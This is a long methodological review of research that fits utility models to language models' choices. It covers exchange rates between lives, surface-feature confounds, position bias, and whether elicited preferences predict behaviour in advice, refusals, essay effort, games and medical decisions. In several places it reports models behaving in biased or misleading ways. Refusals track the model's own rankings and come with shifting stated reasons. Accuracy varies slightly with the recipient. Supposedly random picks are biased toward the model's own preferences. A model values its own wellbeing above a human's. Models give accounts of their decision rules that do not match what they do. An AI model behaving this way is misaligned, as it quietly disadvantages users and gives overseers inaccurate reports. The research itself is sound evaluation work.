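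In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) fitted values to language models' choices between hotel rooms. They dropped several small language models that tended to choose the first option whatever it was, fitted the value model poorly, and appeared to prefer paying more. Dropping a language model because its estimated values look absurd makes the remaining ones look more sensible than language models in general. But the method's failure on small language models and success on large ones still reflects some real difference between them.

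### What a held-out pair can refute

The variances affect how probable a choice is, but not which outcome the model rates as more likely to be chosen. Held-out accuracy therefore depends only on the order of the 500 means. Changing the gaps between the means without changing their order would not alter any predicted choice.

Held-out accuracy therefore tests a ranking of items already on the list. If the kayak appears in a held-out pair, it has already appeared in other pairs, and its utility comes from those. The test checks whether its place in the ranking holds against an item it hasn't been paired with before. Chess ratings are similar. They predict fairly well who will win when two rated players meet for the first time, but they can't predict results for a player who has no rating.

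The Thurstonian model likewise makes no prediction about a 501st outcome. Tom's model of the woman who divided money had a weight that applied to any division, so divisions she had not yet seen could refute it. The 500 utilities don't include a reason why one outcome ranks above another, so a new outcome can't contradict them. A researcher would compare it with some of the others and give it its own utility.

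Reusens and colleagues used a design that allows predictions about new items. They assigned utilities to the features of a hotel room, such as its view, floor and price, and paired 480 possible rooms into 240 choices, using each room once. Any held-out choice would therefore be between two rooms that were not in the fit.

Two results in *Utility Engineering* go beyond the ranking. The researchers offered language models lotteries over outcomes and estimated a utility for each lottery from the resulting choices. In larger language models, the lottery's utility was closer to the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This pattern also held when the language model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the individual candidates. A ranking alone doesn't imply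 either result, so these results are better evidence than held-out accuracy that the sizes of the utilities mean something.

The researchers also predicted the utilities from a simple weighted sum of the language model's internal activity while it read a description of each outcome. With larger language models, this became almost as accurate as fitting each utility separately. Such a formula could assign a utility to a new outcome, so the natural way to test it would be to hold out whole outcomes, along with every pair that contains them. Success would show that the formula is more than a list of scores, but it might still be tracking the length of the description or how popular the outcome is with people.

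Even for outcomes on the list, a high average accuracy may come mostly from easy pairs. Suppose the 50 outcomes on a list are saving 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 lives in each of ten countries. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 1,000 involve different numbers of lives. If the language model always prefers to save more people, a rule that uses only the number of lives predicts all 1,000 correctly. If it guesses the rest, getting about half of those 225 right, it scores about 91 per cent overall without any information about how the model's preferences depend on country.

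Something like the invented example's assumption holds in practice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and the fitted utility within each country, religion or species. On a list like the one in the example, fitted utilities could exceed 85 per cent held-out accuracy and still do no better than guessing when comparing equal numbers of lives in different countries.

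### Exchange rates between lives

Comparisons between countries produced the most alarming results. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

The exchange rate between two countries is then the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a given number in the other. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, American lives ranked below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. In similar exercises, one atheist's life had about the same utility as ten Christian lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers excluded cases where the utilities departed too far from the curve.

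If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is

$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

so it grows exponentially with the gap in utility. Say the slope is 0.5, which means that saving ten times as many people adds 1.15 to the utility. A gap of 1.15 between the countries then gives a rate of 10 to 1. If the gap were 0.70, the rate would be about 4 to 1, and at 1.60 it would be about 25 to 1. The utilities in these experiments lie roughly between −3 and 3, so an error of 0.45 is not large. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake, and "ten Americans for one Japanese" is true only at a particular scale.

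The procedure seeks out pairs with similar utilities, so it collects more close comparisons than a random sample would. But average held-out accuracy over all pairs is still a poor guide to whether the exchange rates can be trusted. To judge that, a reader needs the held-out accuracy on close comparisons alone, for instance between equal numbers of lives in different countries.

Separating values from beliefs is also a long-standing difficulty. The question put to the model is about the state of the world that each description *implies*. If GPT-4o takes news of lives saved in Pakistan as a sign that a whole aid programme has succeeded, the fitted utility includes the value it places on the programme's success as well as on the lives.

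### Orderly choices from a surface feature

A language model that always picked the longer description would be perfectly consistent, with no cycles in its choices. Utilities fitted to those choices would predict practically every held-out pair, but they would measure only the length of the descriptions.

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models make choices that hardly anyone would regard as expressing values, between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. When the models were asked which of two numbers to "put first", they followed numerical order, and a single ranking contradicted only 0.2 per cent of their answers. When they were asked which number they personally preferred, even the best ranking contradicted a third. Consistency alone would therefore suggest that the trivial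 ordering question was the one that measured a real preference.

In the main experiment, each set had about 200 items in 200 pairs. Each language model answered 50 differently worded questions about every pair in both orders, making 20,000 choices per set. The table shows how often the item with more of a given feature won, leaving out ties.

| Feature | Range across five language models | Range in three random rankings |
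|---|---|---|
| Higher number | 70–79% | 41–55% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% | 47–51% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% | 48–49% |
| Name begins with a vowel | 60–76% | 40–48% |
| Name has more soft, "bouba" sounds | 53–62% | 48–58% |

A language model might have some unrelated ranking of the items that the features line up with by chance. To check this, Blumer and colleagues shuffled the items 25,000 times, treated each shuffle as the true ranking, and used it to decide the same comparisons. The preference for higher numbers is far stronger than in any of the three random rankings shown. The preference for soft sounds, which gave the study its title, is much weaker, and was nearly as strong in one of the three random rankings.

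Every one of those shuffles is consistent, so with enough comparisons, fitted utilities would predict its held-out choices very accurately. Held-out accuracy therefore can't distinguish a ranking based on reasons from a random one. A model built from features can, because it makes predictions about items it has not seen. Blumer and colleagues fitted such a model, then constructed pairs that differed, as far as possible, in a single feature. The model's predicted win rates correlated with the actual ones at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

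Two of the language models had seemed to avoid multiples of ten, but in the new pairs, with the other features held roughly constant, multiples of ten won well over half the time. So a feature can be correlated with losing without causing an item to lose.

When the votes from all 50 wordings were pooled, a single ranking agreed with 93 per cent of choices between baby names, 91 per cent between cities and 83 per cent between numbers. These figures come from an earlier set of comparisons, in which every item was paired with every other, and they measure fit rather than held-out accuracy. They are still close to the scores that researchers have taken as evidence of a value system, even for a subject as minor as baby names.

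Mazeika and colleagues ran a control that addresses part of this objection. They translated the outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, remained strongly correlated across languages. Translation into Chinese removes English sounds and first letters, but it might preserve differences in length, since a long description usually stays long. Surface features also probably matter most when nothing else separates two options, whereas an asteroid impact and a free kayak differ in substance. Surface features are therefore unlikely to explain the broad ranking of outcomes, but they could easily affect the close comparisons behind the exchange rates.

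### Position and indifference

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the language models in the baby-name study, chose whichever name came first 82 per cent of the time. But position alone can't produce high accuracy in *Utility Engineering*, because it averages over both orders. A language model that always answered "A" would choose every outcome half the time, so all its utilities would be equal.

Even capable language models sometimes give the same letter when the two options are swapped. Where they had no firm favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the car over $1,000 and always chose $10,000 over the car. Across many language models, counting such cases as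 50–50 also made the utilities considerably better at predicting held-out pairs.

A language model that slightly preferred the car to $3,000 would give the same answers if it also had a bias towards "A" strong enough to outweigh weak preferences. Averaging would then record its weak preference as indifference. This hardly affects the ranking as a whole, but it can distort an exchange rate, which depends on exactly where the model is indifferent.

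A more direct approach is to let the language model say that it is indifferent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* failed to replicate when models had this option. This is a serious problem for interpreting the forced choices as strong preferences. It is less damaging to the claim that the choices are orderly, since a person might sincerely say that she has no preference between saving an American and saving a Japanese person, and still lean the same way every time she has to choose.

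### Agreement with common opinion

Many of the 500 outcomes are uncontroversial. People would rather receive $500,000 than $10, and would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid hit the Earth. A language model trained on human writing could answer by predicting what most people would say, and its choices would then be orderly because public opinion on these matters is orderly.

This account also explains why accuracy rises with model size, since larger language models are better at predicting what people write. It explains another finding of Mazeika and colleagues, that the utilities of different language models become more alike as the models grow. They suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Translating the questions or adding typing errors doesn't test this account, because common opinion stays the same.

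A language model can easily produce structured choices on someone else's behalf, as their experiment with politicians illustrates. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump a correlation of 0.13. The same model produced all of these sets, so the fact that it also produces one without such an instruction is weak evidence that this set is its own.

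The exchange rates are the best evidence that the language model does more than echo public opinion. Hardly anyone would say that a Japanese life is worth ten American ones, or that GPT-4o's wellbeing matters more than a middle-class American's, so a model that merely echoed public opinion shouldn't rank them this way. But held-out accuracy supports these results the least.

### Changing the question

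Mazeika and colleagues also changed the questions' capitals, punctuation and spacing, reworded them, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long extracts from software-engineering work. In both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. They compared the results with randomly generated utilities, which is a weak baseline because any stable habit would beat it.

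Results have been less stable in other formats. Khan and colleagues gave five language models 180 survey questions with four-point answer scales, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between human answers from 15 countries. But language models are known to have trouble with rating scales, and offering a choice between two options in both orders avoids some of that trouble. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against surveys of an AI's opinions than against fitted utilities.

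In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five language models make the same pairwise choices among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category changed substantially, and the typical exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47. With the slope of 0.5 used above, a change of 0.45 in utility is enough to shift an exchange rate by that much.

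A language model may write what suits a Reddit post without changing its values, as a speechwriter does. But then the bare question is just one more setting, and the model's answer to it may not reveal its values either. When Trhlik and colleagues asked five language models which of two countries had better "vibes" or a more interesting culture, all five leaned further towards richer countries under the bare question than on average across the settings.

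In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used amounts of money to test the sizes of utilities directly. They described a user's tastes to a language model, then asked it for the most she would pay for each of two flights, apartments or hotel rooms, and for the change in one price that would make her indifferent between them. Suppose the model answers that she would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $380 for another, and the rooms cost $250 and $290. The first room would leave her $50 better off and the second $90, so the second price would have to rise by $40 to make her indifferent. If the model answers that it must fall by $10, no single set of dollar values fits both kinds of answer.

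The researchers asked each of six language models 300 such questions, 15 times per question, and looked for the dollar values that best matched all the average answers. The errors are percentages of typical prices.

| Language model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Clear disagreements between the two kinds of question, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 |
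| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 |

For all six, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that one set of values for each user could account for the answers. The two ways of asking favoured different offers in between one and six of the 48 comparisons. Qwen had the largest error on hotels and the fewest clear disagreements, probably because noisier answers make disagreements harder to establish.

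The small errors for flights are weaker evidence of consistent answers than they seem. For each user, the researchers fitted 19 free values to 38 average answers about flights, but only three values to 23 answers about hotels. With one parameter for every two data points, the flight model can closely fit answers that are quite inconsistent.

The study by Ford and colleagues includes a kind of check that held-out pairs can't provide, because held-out pairs use the same question format as the pairs used for fitting. A language model could rank every flight in perfect order and still give two incompatible answers about how much better one is than another. The study doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, because it concerns a described user's tastes and uses numerical answers instead of choices. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study had no human group for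 comparison.

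## Whether fitted values predict an AI's behaviour in other tasks

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. This would matter a great deal if GPT-4o also did worse work for people from the countries it ranked lower, but much less if the ranking appeared only in forced choices between A and B. Testing on held-out pairs can't show which is true. In 2026, several research groups therefore measured language models' values in one setting and checked whether the same values appeared in another.

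### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five unnamed frontier models from two companies. They took 72 entities that could receive donations, asked each model which it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, and converted the answers into ratings like those used for chess players. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities directly. The two orderings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

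In separate conversations, the models chose which of two entities a user should donate to. Ratings based on this advice correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models instead divided $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are very high, but the advice question nearly repeats the preference question. The pairwise advice matches the pairwise preferences even better than the two measures of preference match each other, so the shared format probably contributes. A model that answered both questions by repeating popular opinion of the entities would produce equally high figures.

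Refusals are less like the original question. The models often declined to give advice, so Slama and colleagues resubmitted each question up to 100 times and counted the attempts needed to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also cited different reasons for refusing, calling the donation a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the most-preferred quarter.

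A user could not tell that a refusal depended on the model's ranking of the entity. But the ranking may not have caused the refusal. Developers train models to be careful about controversial subjects, so an entity could both rank low and lead to refusals because it is controversial.

### Accuracy on behalf of a preferred cause

Slama and colleagues then tested the models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that a user was taking part in a competition and that correct answers would earn money for a named entity. The table shows how the results correlated with preference. A positive figure means that the models gave more correct answers, or refused less often, when the money would go to entities they preferred.

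| Model | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | No significant relationship | Never refused |
| B | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | No significant relationship | 0.23 (not significant) |

Model D's −0.24 missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, but they found a significant negative correlation on a second set of questions. So two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, and one did slightly worse.

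Model C's preferences predict the order of its accuracy scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But a rank correlation measures only how consistently accuracy rises with preference, and here the rise is small. Model C answered 88.9 per cent of the questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most-preferred ones. That is a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427, too small to matter much to a user.

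Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks in which the model could run programs and search the web, but they warn that these tests had little statistical power. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. Each model attempted every task five times for each of its five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. If a model succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, an experiment of this size could easily miss a gap of 3 percentage points on GAIA or 5 on Cybench. Model C's gap on the reading questions was 0.6 points, so these tests could have missed an effect several times larger.

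Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and they say they did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

### Offering a model what it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests more directly whether preferences affect effort. They studied DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

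Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the piece won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the offer. The table includes several other comparisons and excludes ties.

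| Version tested | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome | Standard prompt used in the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Instruction to make an effort | Same prompt without it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

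The effort instruction raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent, 26.8 points above chance, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges noticed when they did. Without this result, the 51.2 per cent win rate for preferred outcomes would be hard to interpret. If the models had already been writing as well as they could, or the judges had been unable to tell better work from worse, the win rate would have been near 50 per cent however much the models cared about the outcomes. The interval for preferred outcomes allows a rise of at most 3.6 points above chance.

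The length of the texts shows the same contrast. On average, an effort instruction made essays 17 words longer and failure reports 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 and 1.6 words, respectively.

Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant preference effect. This is weaker evidence than the average win rate, because each combination had at most 300 comparisons and, after correcting for 28 tests, a win rate had to reach about 59 per cent to count as significant. An average near 50 per cent could also result from one model working harder for outcomes it prefers and another doing the opposite, as Slama and colleagues' models C and D did on the reading questions.

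### What the null result leaves open

The utilities describe choices between outcomes and don't imply how hard a model will work to bring an outcome about. To predict effort, a researcher has to assume that the model connects better writing with a better chance of winning and adjusts its effort to the stakes. A human translator may much prefer one charity to another and still put the same ordinary care into a job for either. Slama and colleagues suggest that language models may behave like this because developers train them to be helpful whatever the task is for.

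The comparison with the effort instruction does not settle this, because developers also train models to follow instructions. An instruction to write better could therefore improve a model's writing even if no reward would.

The models may not have believed the offer, since it is hard to believe that a sponsor would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness if an essay won a competition. A commenter in the online discussion *do llms have desires* admitted that it is difficult to tell an AI that lives depend on its essay while keeping the task realistic. Someone replied that researchers have to balance realism against the risk of hinting to the model how they want it to behave.

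The models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful, which counts against the idea that they simply ignored the offer. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the mention of those causes, whether or not they thought the money was real.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out some other explanations. Larger differences in utility between the two offers did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. They conclude that preferences elicited in this way "do not serve as behavioral incentives", which is fair for the offers and tasks they tested.

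Their experiment provides less evidence about the exchange rates between nationalities, because it did not isolate the effect of nationality. In three of their four lists, fitted utility closely followed the number of people or animals saved, so the preferred outcomes must mostly have been the ones that saved more. Still, if the models don't write better essays to save more people, they are unlikely to do so to save people of a favoured nationality.

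### Tests on larger commercial models

Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested models closer to the frontier (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8), although newer flagship models have appeared since. They used direct ratings rather than fitted utilities, asking the models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. Then, in new conversations, they asked the models to help some friends in Los Angeles by picking one of two activities completely at random.

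A model that followed this request would pick each activity about half the time. GPT-5.5 tended to pick activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. With a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, the correlation fell to 0.53. The model could have decided before reading the clock that an even last digit meant the first option, but it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation was only 0.14.

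Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their maximum reasoning setting. The correlations were 0.68 and 0.46 at the next setting down, without tools. So the amount of reasoning a developer or user allows can determine whether a preference affects the answer.

The ratings clearly predict the picks, but they may not measure what the model itself likes. A model might rate a hike highly, and then pick it, because it thinks a hike would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues also asked for ratings of what would be good for the user, and these predicted GPT-5.5's picks almost as well, with a correlation of 0.80. Each set of ratings improved the prediction even after accounting for the other. For Claude Opus 4.8 at the lower setting, the ratings of what was good for the user predicted the picks better than the original ratings did.

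In a smaller, exploratory experiment, the same researchers told models to send someone Bitcoin using a tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up. All the models made more attempts for some recipients than for others, which the researchers interpret as the models trying harder for recipients they favour.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's null result, but the tasks are different. A model has to decide whether to keep retrying a failed payment, and its view of the recipient can directly affect that decision. When it writes an essay, it never separately decides how good the essay should be. Persistence also depends on more than who receives the money, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient, more often than when they were assigned the same recipients. For GPT-5.5, free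 choice ranked only ninth out of 15 conditions.

### Fitting values in games

None of these experiments carried a complete value model from one task to another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which are small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines. Their utility function extends the one fitted to the woman who divided money with a stranger:

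$$U = \frac{1}{10}\Big\{ m\,\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - q\,|X-Y| + g\,E \Big\}$$

*X* is the model's own money, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight *m* is on money as a whole, and *a* is the share of that weight given to the partner's money. If only money matters, *m* is 1 and *a* is the same as the woman's *w*. The weight *q* penalises inequality, or rewards it if negative, and *g* is the weight on the environment. The researchers require *m*, *g* and the absolute value of *q* to add up to 1, so only three of the four weights are free.

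Five more parameters describe how the model turns these values into actions:

- the precision, which plays the same role as λ in the logit rule;
- a discount factor, for how much later rounds count;
- the probability of planning only one step ahead;
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action;
- a lapse rate, for choices made entirely at random.

A player who contributes little to a common fund may be selfish, or may not be thinking about later rounds. Abels and colleagues admit that estimating values and mistakes together does not guarantee a single way to separate them.

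The models played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt described the script's rule. Each game lasted up to five rounds, with ten tokens per round. In the public-goods game, players contribute to a common fund. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some of the money they kept if their combined contributions are too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. The players' choices also affect the environment.

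The researchers also gave the models 15 elicitation tasks made up of one-off choices, including Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's divisions of money. Ten were established and five were new. Since these tasks have no later rounds, the researchers fitted only the weights, precision and lapse rate.

### Generous answers and selfish play

Without any instructions about what to value, all three models appeared much more generous in the elicitation tasks than in the games. In the elicitation tasks, *a* was about one half, meaning the models valued a token for the partner about as much as a token for themselves, but in every game it was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in elicitation, substantially lower in the games, and close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game. Inequality hardly mattered in either setting.

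A difference of this size can reverse a prediction. In the public-goods game, contributing costs the contributor money but raises the two players' total. If we ignore the environment and scenarios in which the players earn at different rates, a player with *a* = 0.5 should contribute everything, and one with *a* = 0 should contribute nothing.

Abels and colleagues checked the difference in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than the elicited values predicted, so shortsightedness can't explain the difference.

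The games may not have revealed the models' real values any better than the elicitation tasks did. A partner that follows an announced rule may look like a computer program, and a model that cares about people has little reason to care about a program's earnings. The utility function has no term for who the partner is, so this would lower the fitted *a*.

The wording of a task may also affect what a model chooses. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), language models chose between a premium product and a cheaper alternative. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure, such as buying a special treat, as when it contained one about practical use. Abels and colleagues wrote only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the description.

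### Recovering instructed values

A researcher doesn't know the true values of an uninstructed model, so Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value. They wrote 24 persona profiles in ordinary language. One persona cared only about its own money, and another gave equal weight to money and the environment. Every profile except one, which cared about nothing, corresponded to specific values of the four weights. They then compared the fitted weights with the intended ones. The table shows averages.

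| Weight | Intended | Fitted to games | Fitted to elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share, *a* | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality, *q* | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money, *m* | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The method easily distinguishes a persona told to care only about itself from one told to care only about its partner, but it is much less reliable for personas in between. In the games, the fitted values were almost the same for personas with intended weights on money of one third and one half.

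The overall correlation between intended and fitted weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public-goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in elicitation. High correlations are easier to reach when many of the intended weights are at the extremes, because even a method that could only tell very low weights from very high ones would produce them.

When values fitted in one task fail to predict behaviour in another, it is hard to tell why. Models given personas that cared only about the environment had a fitted *g* of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Either the models followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or their choices there revealed less about how much they cared. Fitting values to the choices of a program that always acts on known weights would show which games can measure those weights.

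Abels and colleagues found evidence that some of the departures from the instructions were real. They held the weights at their intended values, re-estimated the five behavioural parameters, and predicted choices in scenarios they had set aside. To prevent leakage, they either set aside all repetitions of a scenario or used them all for fitting. The model with freely fitted weights predicted better on all six of their measures in every game. The free weights could still be compensating for a fault elsewhere in the model, much as random lapses inflated the estimated generosity of the woman who sometimes answered without reading.

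### Carrying the parameters to another game

The strictest test carries every parameter over unchanged. Abels and colleagues fitted a model to one game and used it to predict the same persona's choices in another. They compared it with a planner that had the persona's intended weights and nearly always took the best action. In most transfers, the fitted model predicted the persona's choices correctly at least as often as the planner, and in every transfer it gave the observed choices a higher probability.

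Comparing probabilities is unfair to a planner that gives every prediction a probability near 1, because it incurs a huge penalty whenever it is wrong. Suppose it gives the most likely action a probability of 0.999 and each of the other 10 actions 0.0001. Another predictor ranks the same action first every time but gives it 0.7 and each of the others 0.03. Both are right 70 per cent of the time, but the planner's penalty for each error is much larger.

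| Predictor | Correct | Average penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 70% | 2.76 |
| Same favourites, less certain | 70% | 1.30 |
| Equal probability for all 11 actions | 9% | 2.40 |

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the action taken. The nearly certain predictor scores worse than one with no information, although it is right 70 per cent of the time. The less certain predictor scores far better with no more information about the agent's values. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's near-certainty accounts for most of the transferred model's advantage on this measure.

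The share of correct predictions is a fairer measure because it ignores how confident each predictor was. The transferred model did at least as well as the planner in most cases, and better in every transfer to the collective-risk game. It did slightly worse for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public-goods game. Its predictions of how much money and environmental benefit the choices would produce were more mixed, and were worse than the planner's in every transfer from the common-pool game to the public-goods game.

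Even the share of correct predictions doesn't test the fitted values alone, because the researchers also carried over the behavioural parameters. A lapse rate can't change which action the value model ranks first, but a tendency to repeat the last action or a short planning horizon can. If a language model often repeats its last action in all three games, a fit to one game will help predict its actions in the others even if the fitted value weights are wrong.

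The fitted weights can also be compared across games without the behavioural parameters. Weights fitted to one game usually correlated with weights fitted to another about as strongly as the intended weights did. For money and the environment, they correlated more strongly than the elicited weights did. Most of this agreement could come from the instructions, because a persona told to care about the environment will tend to do so in both games.

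The inequality weights from two games generally agreed better with each other than with the instructions, so the models may have departed from the instructions in the same way in both games. But the researchers used the same utility function and starting assumptions for every game, and a flaw in either could produce the same departures.

A better comparison would give the planner the intended weights and the behavioural parameters from the other game. Any remaining advantage for the transferred model would have to come from its fitted weights. The published transfer scores also average over the 23 personas with definite intended weights and leave out the models with no persona, so they do not show whether those models' values carry over between games.

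## Refitting an AI's values after an intervention

People who use language models for decisions often try to change how a model weighs the possible outcomes, usually by adding an instruction to the prompt. A researcher with a fitted value model can forecast the effect before seeing any new decisions, or wait for those decisions and re-estimate the value model's parameters from them. Yamin and colleagues did both in their study of medical diagnoses, and re-estimating gave much higher correlations between predicted and actual effects.

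### Three costs and a probability

Yamin and colleagues used descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and of crying infants who might have colic. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, treating GPT-5 at minimal and at high reasoning as two models. In one conversation, a model reported the probability that the patient was ill. In another, it said whether it could make a decision about the patient and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. If it said it could not decide, they counted this as deferring.

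Let *p* be the reported probability, *F* the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed case and *D* the cost of deferring. Correct diagnoses cost nothing, so the expected losses are

$$\text{ill: } (1-p)F \qquad\quad \text{not ill: } pM \qquad\quad \text{defer: } D$$

A logit rule turns these losses into choice probabilities, and only the ratios between *F*, *M* and *D* are interpretable. If *F* is 1, *M* is 2 and *D* is 0.3, the best action is "not ill" when *p* is below 0.15, "ill" when it is above 0.7, and deferral in between. If *D* falls to 0.05, deferral is best for every *p* from 0.025 to 0.95.

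Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs separately for each language model and illness, and counted how often the model took the action that was best under those costs. They made the same count using costs that the models gave when asked, either in general or for a particular patient.

| Language model | Match with fitted costs | Match with costs stated in general | Match with costs stated for each patient |
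|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

They conclude that language models describe their own decision rules poorly. But they had asked each model how much relative weight each kind of error *should* get, in a prompt about designing a decision-support system or diagnosing a particular patient. A doctor who sincerely believes that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm may not act on that belief in the clinic. The low figures show that the models' recommendations differ from their decisions, which matters to anyone relying on the recommendations, but are weaker evidence that a model would misdescribe its own decisions if asked about them directly.

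### Fit, and the commonest action

The accuracy figures for the fitted costs do not appear to come from held-out data. The score counts matches over the same decisions used to estimate the costs, and the appendix, which breaks the scores down by illness, mentions no held-out patients. This gives the fitted costs an advantage over the stated costs, which came from a separate question.

This probably makes little difference to the larger gaps in the table, because each fit has three free parameters and about 200 patients, so overfitting should be slight. But it could easily account for the 0.9-point lead of Llama's fitted costs over the costs it stated for each patient. In four of the 16 combinations of language model and illness, three of them involving Llama, at least one set of stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. This is possible because maximum-likelihood fitting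 does not always find the costs that match the most decisions.

A more serious problem is that a language model may take the same action nearly every time. Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred under the baseline prompt. A rule that always predicts deferral would match those decisions very well without using any costs or probabilities.

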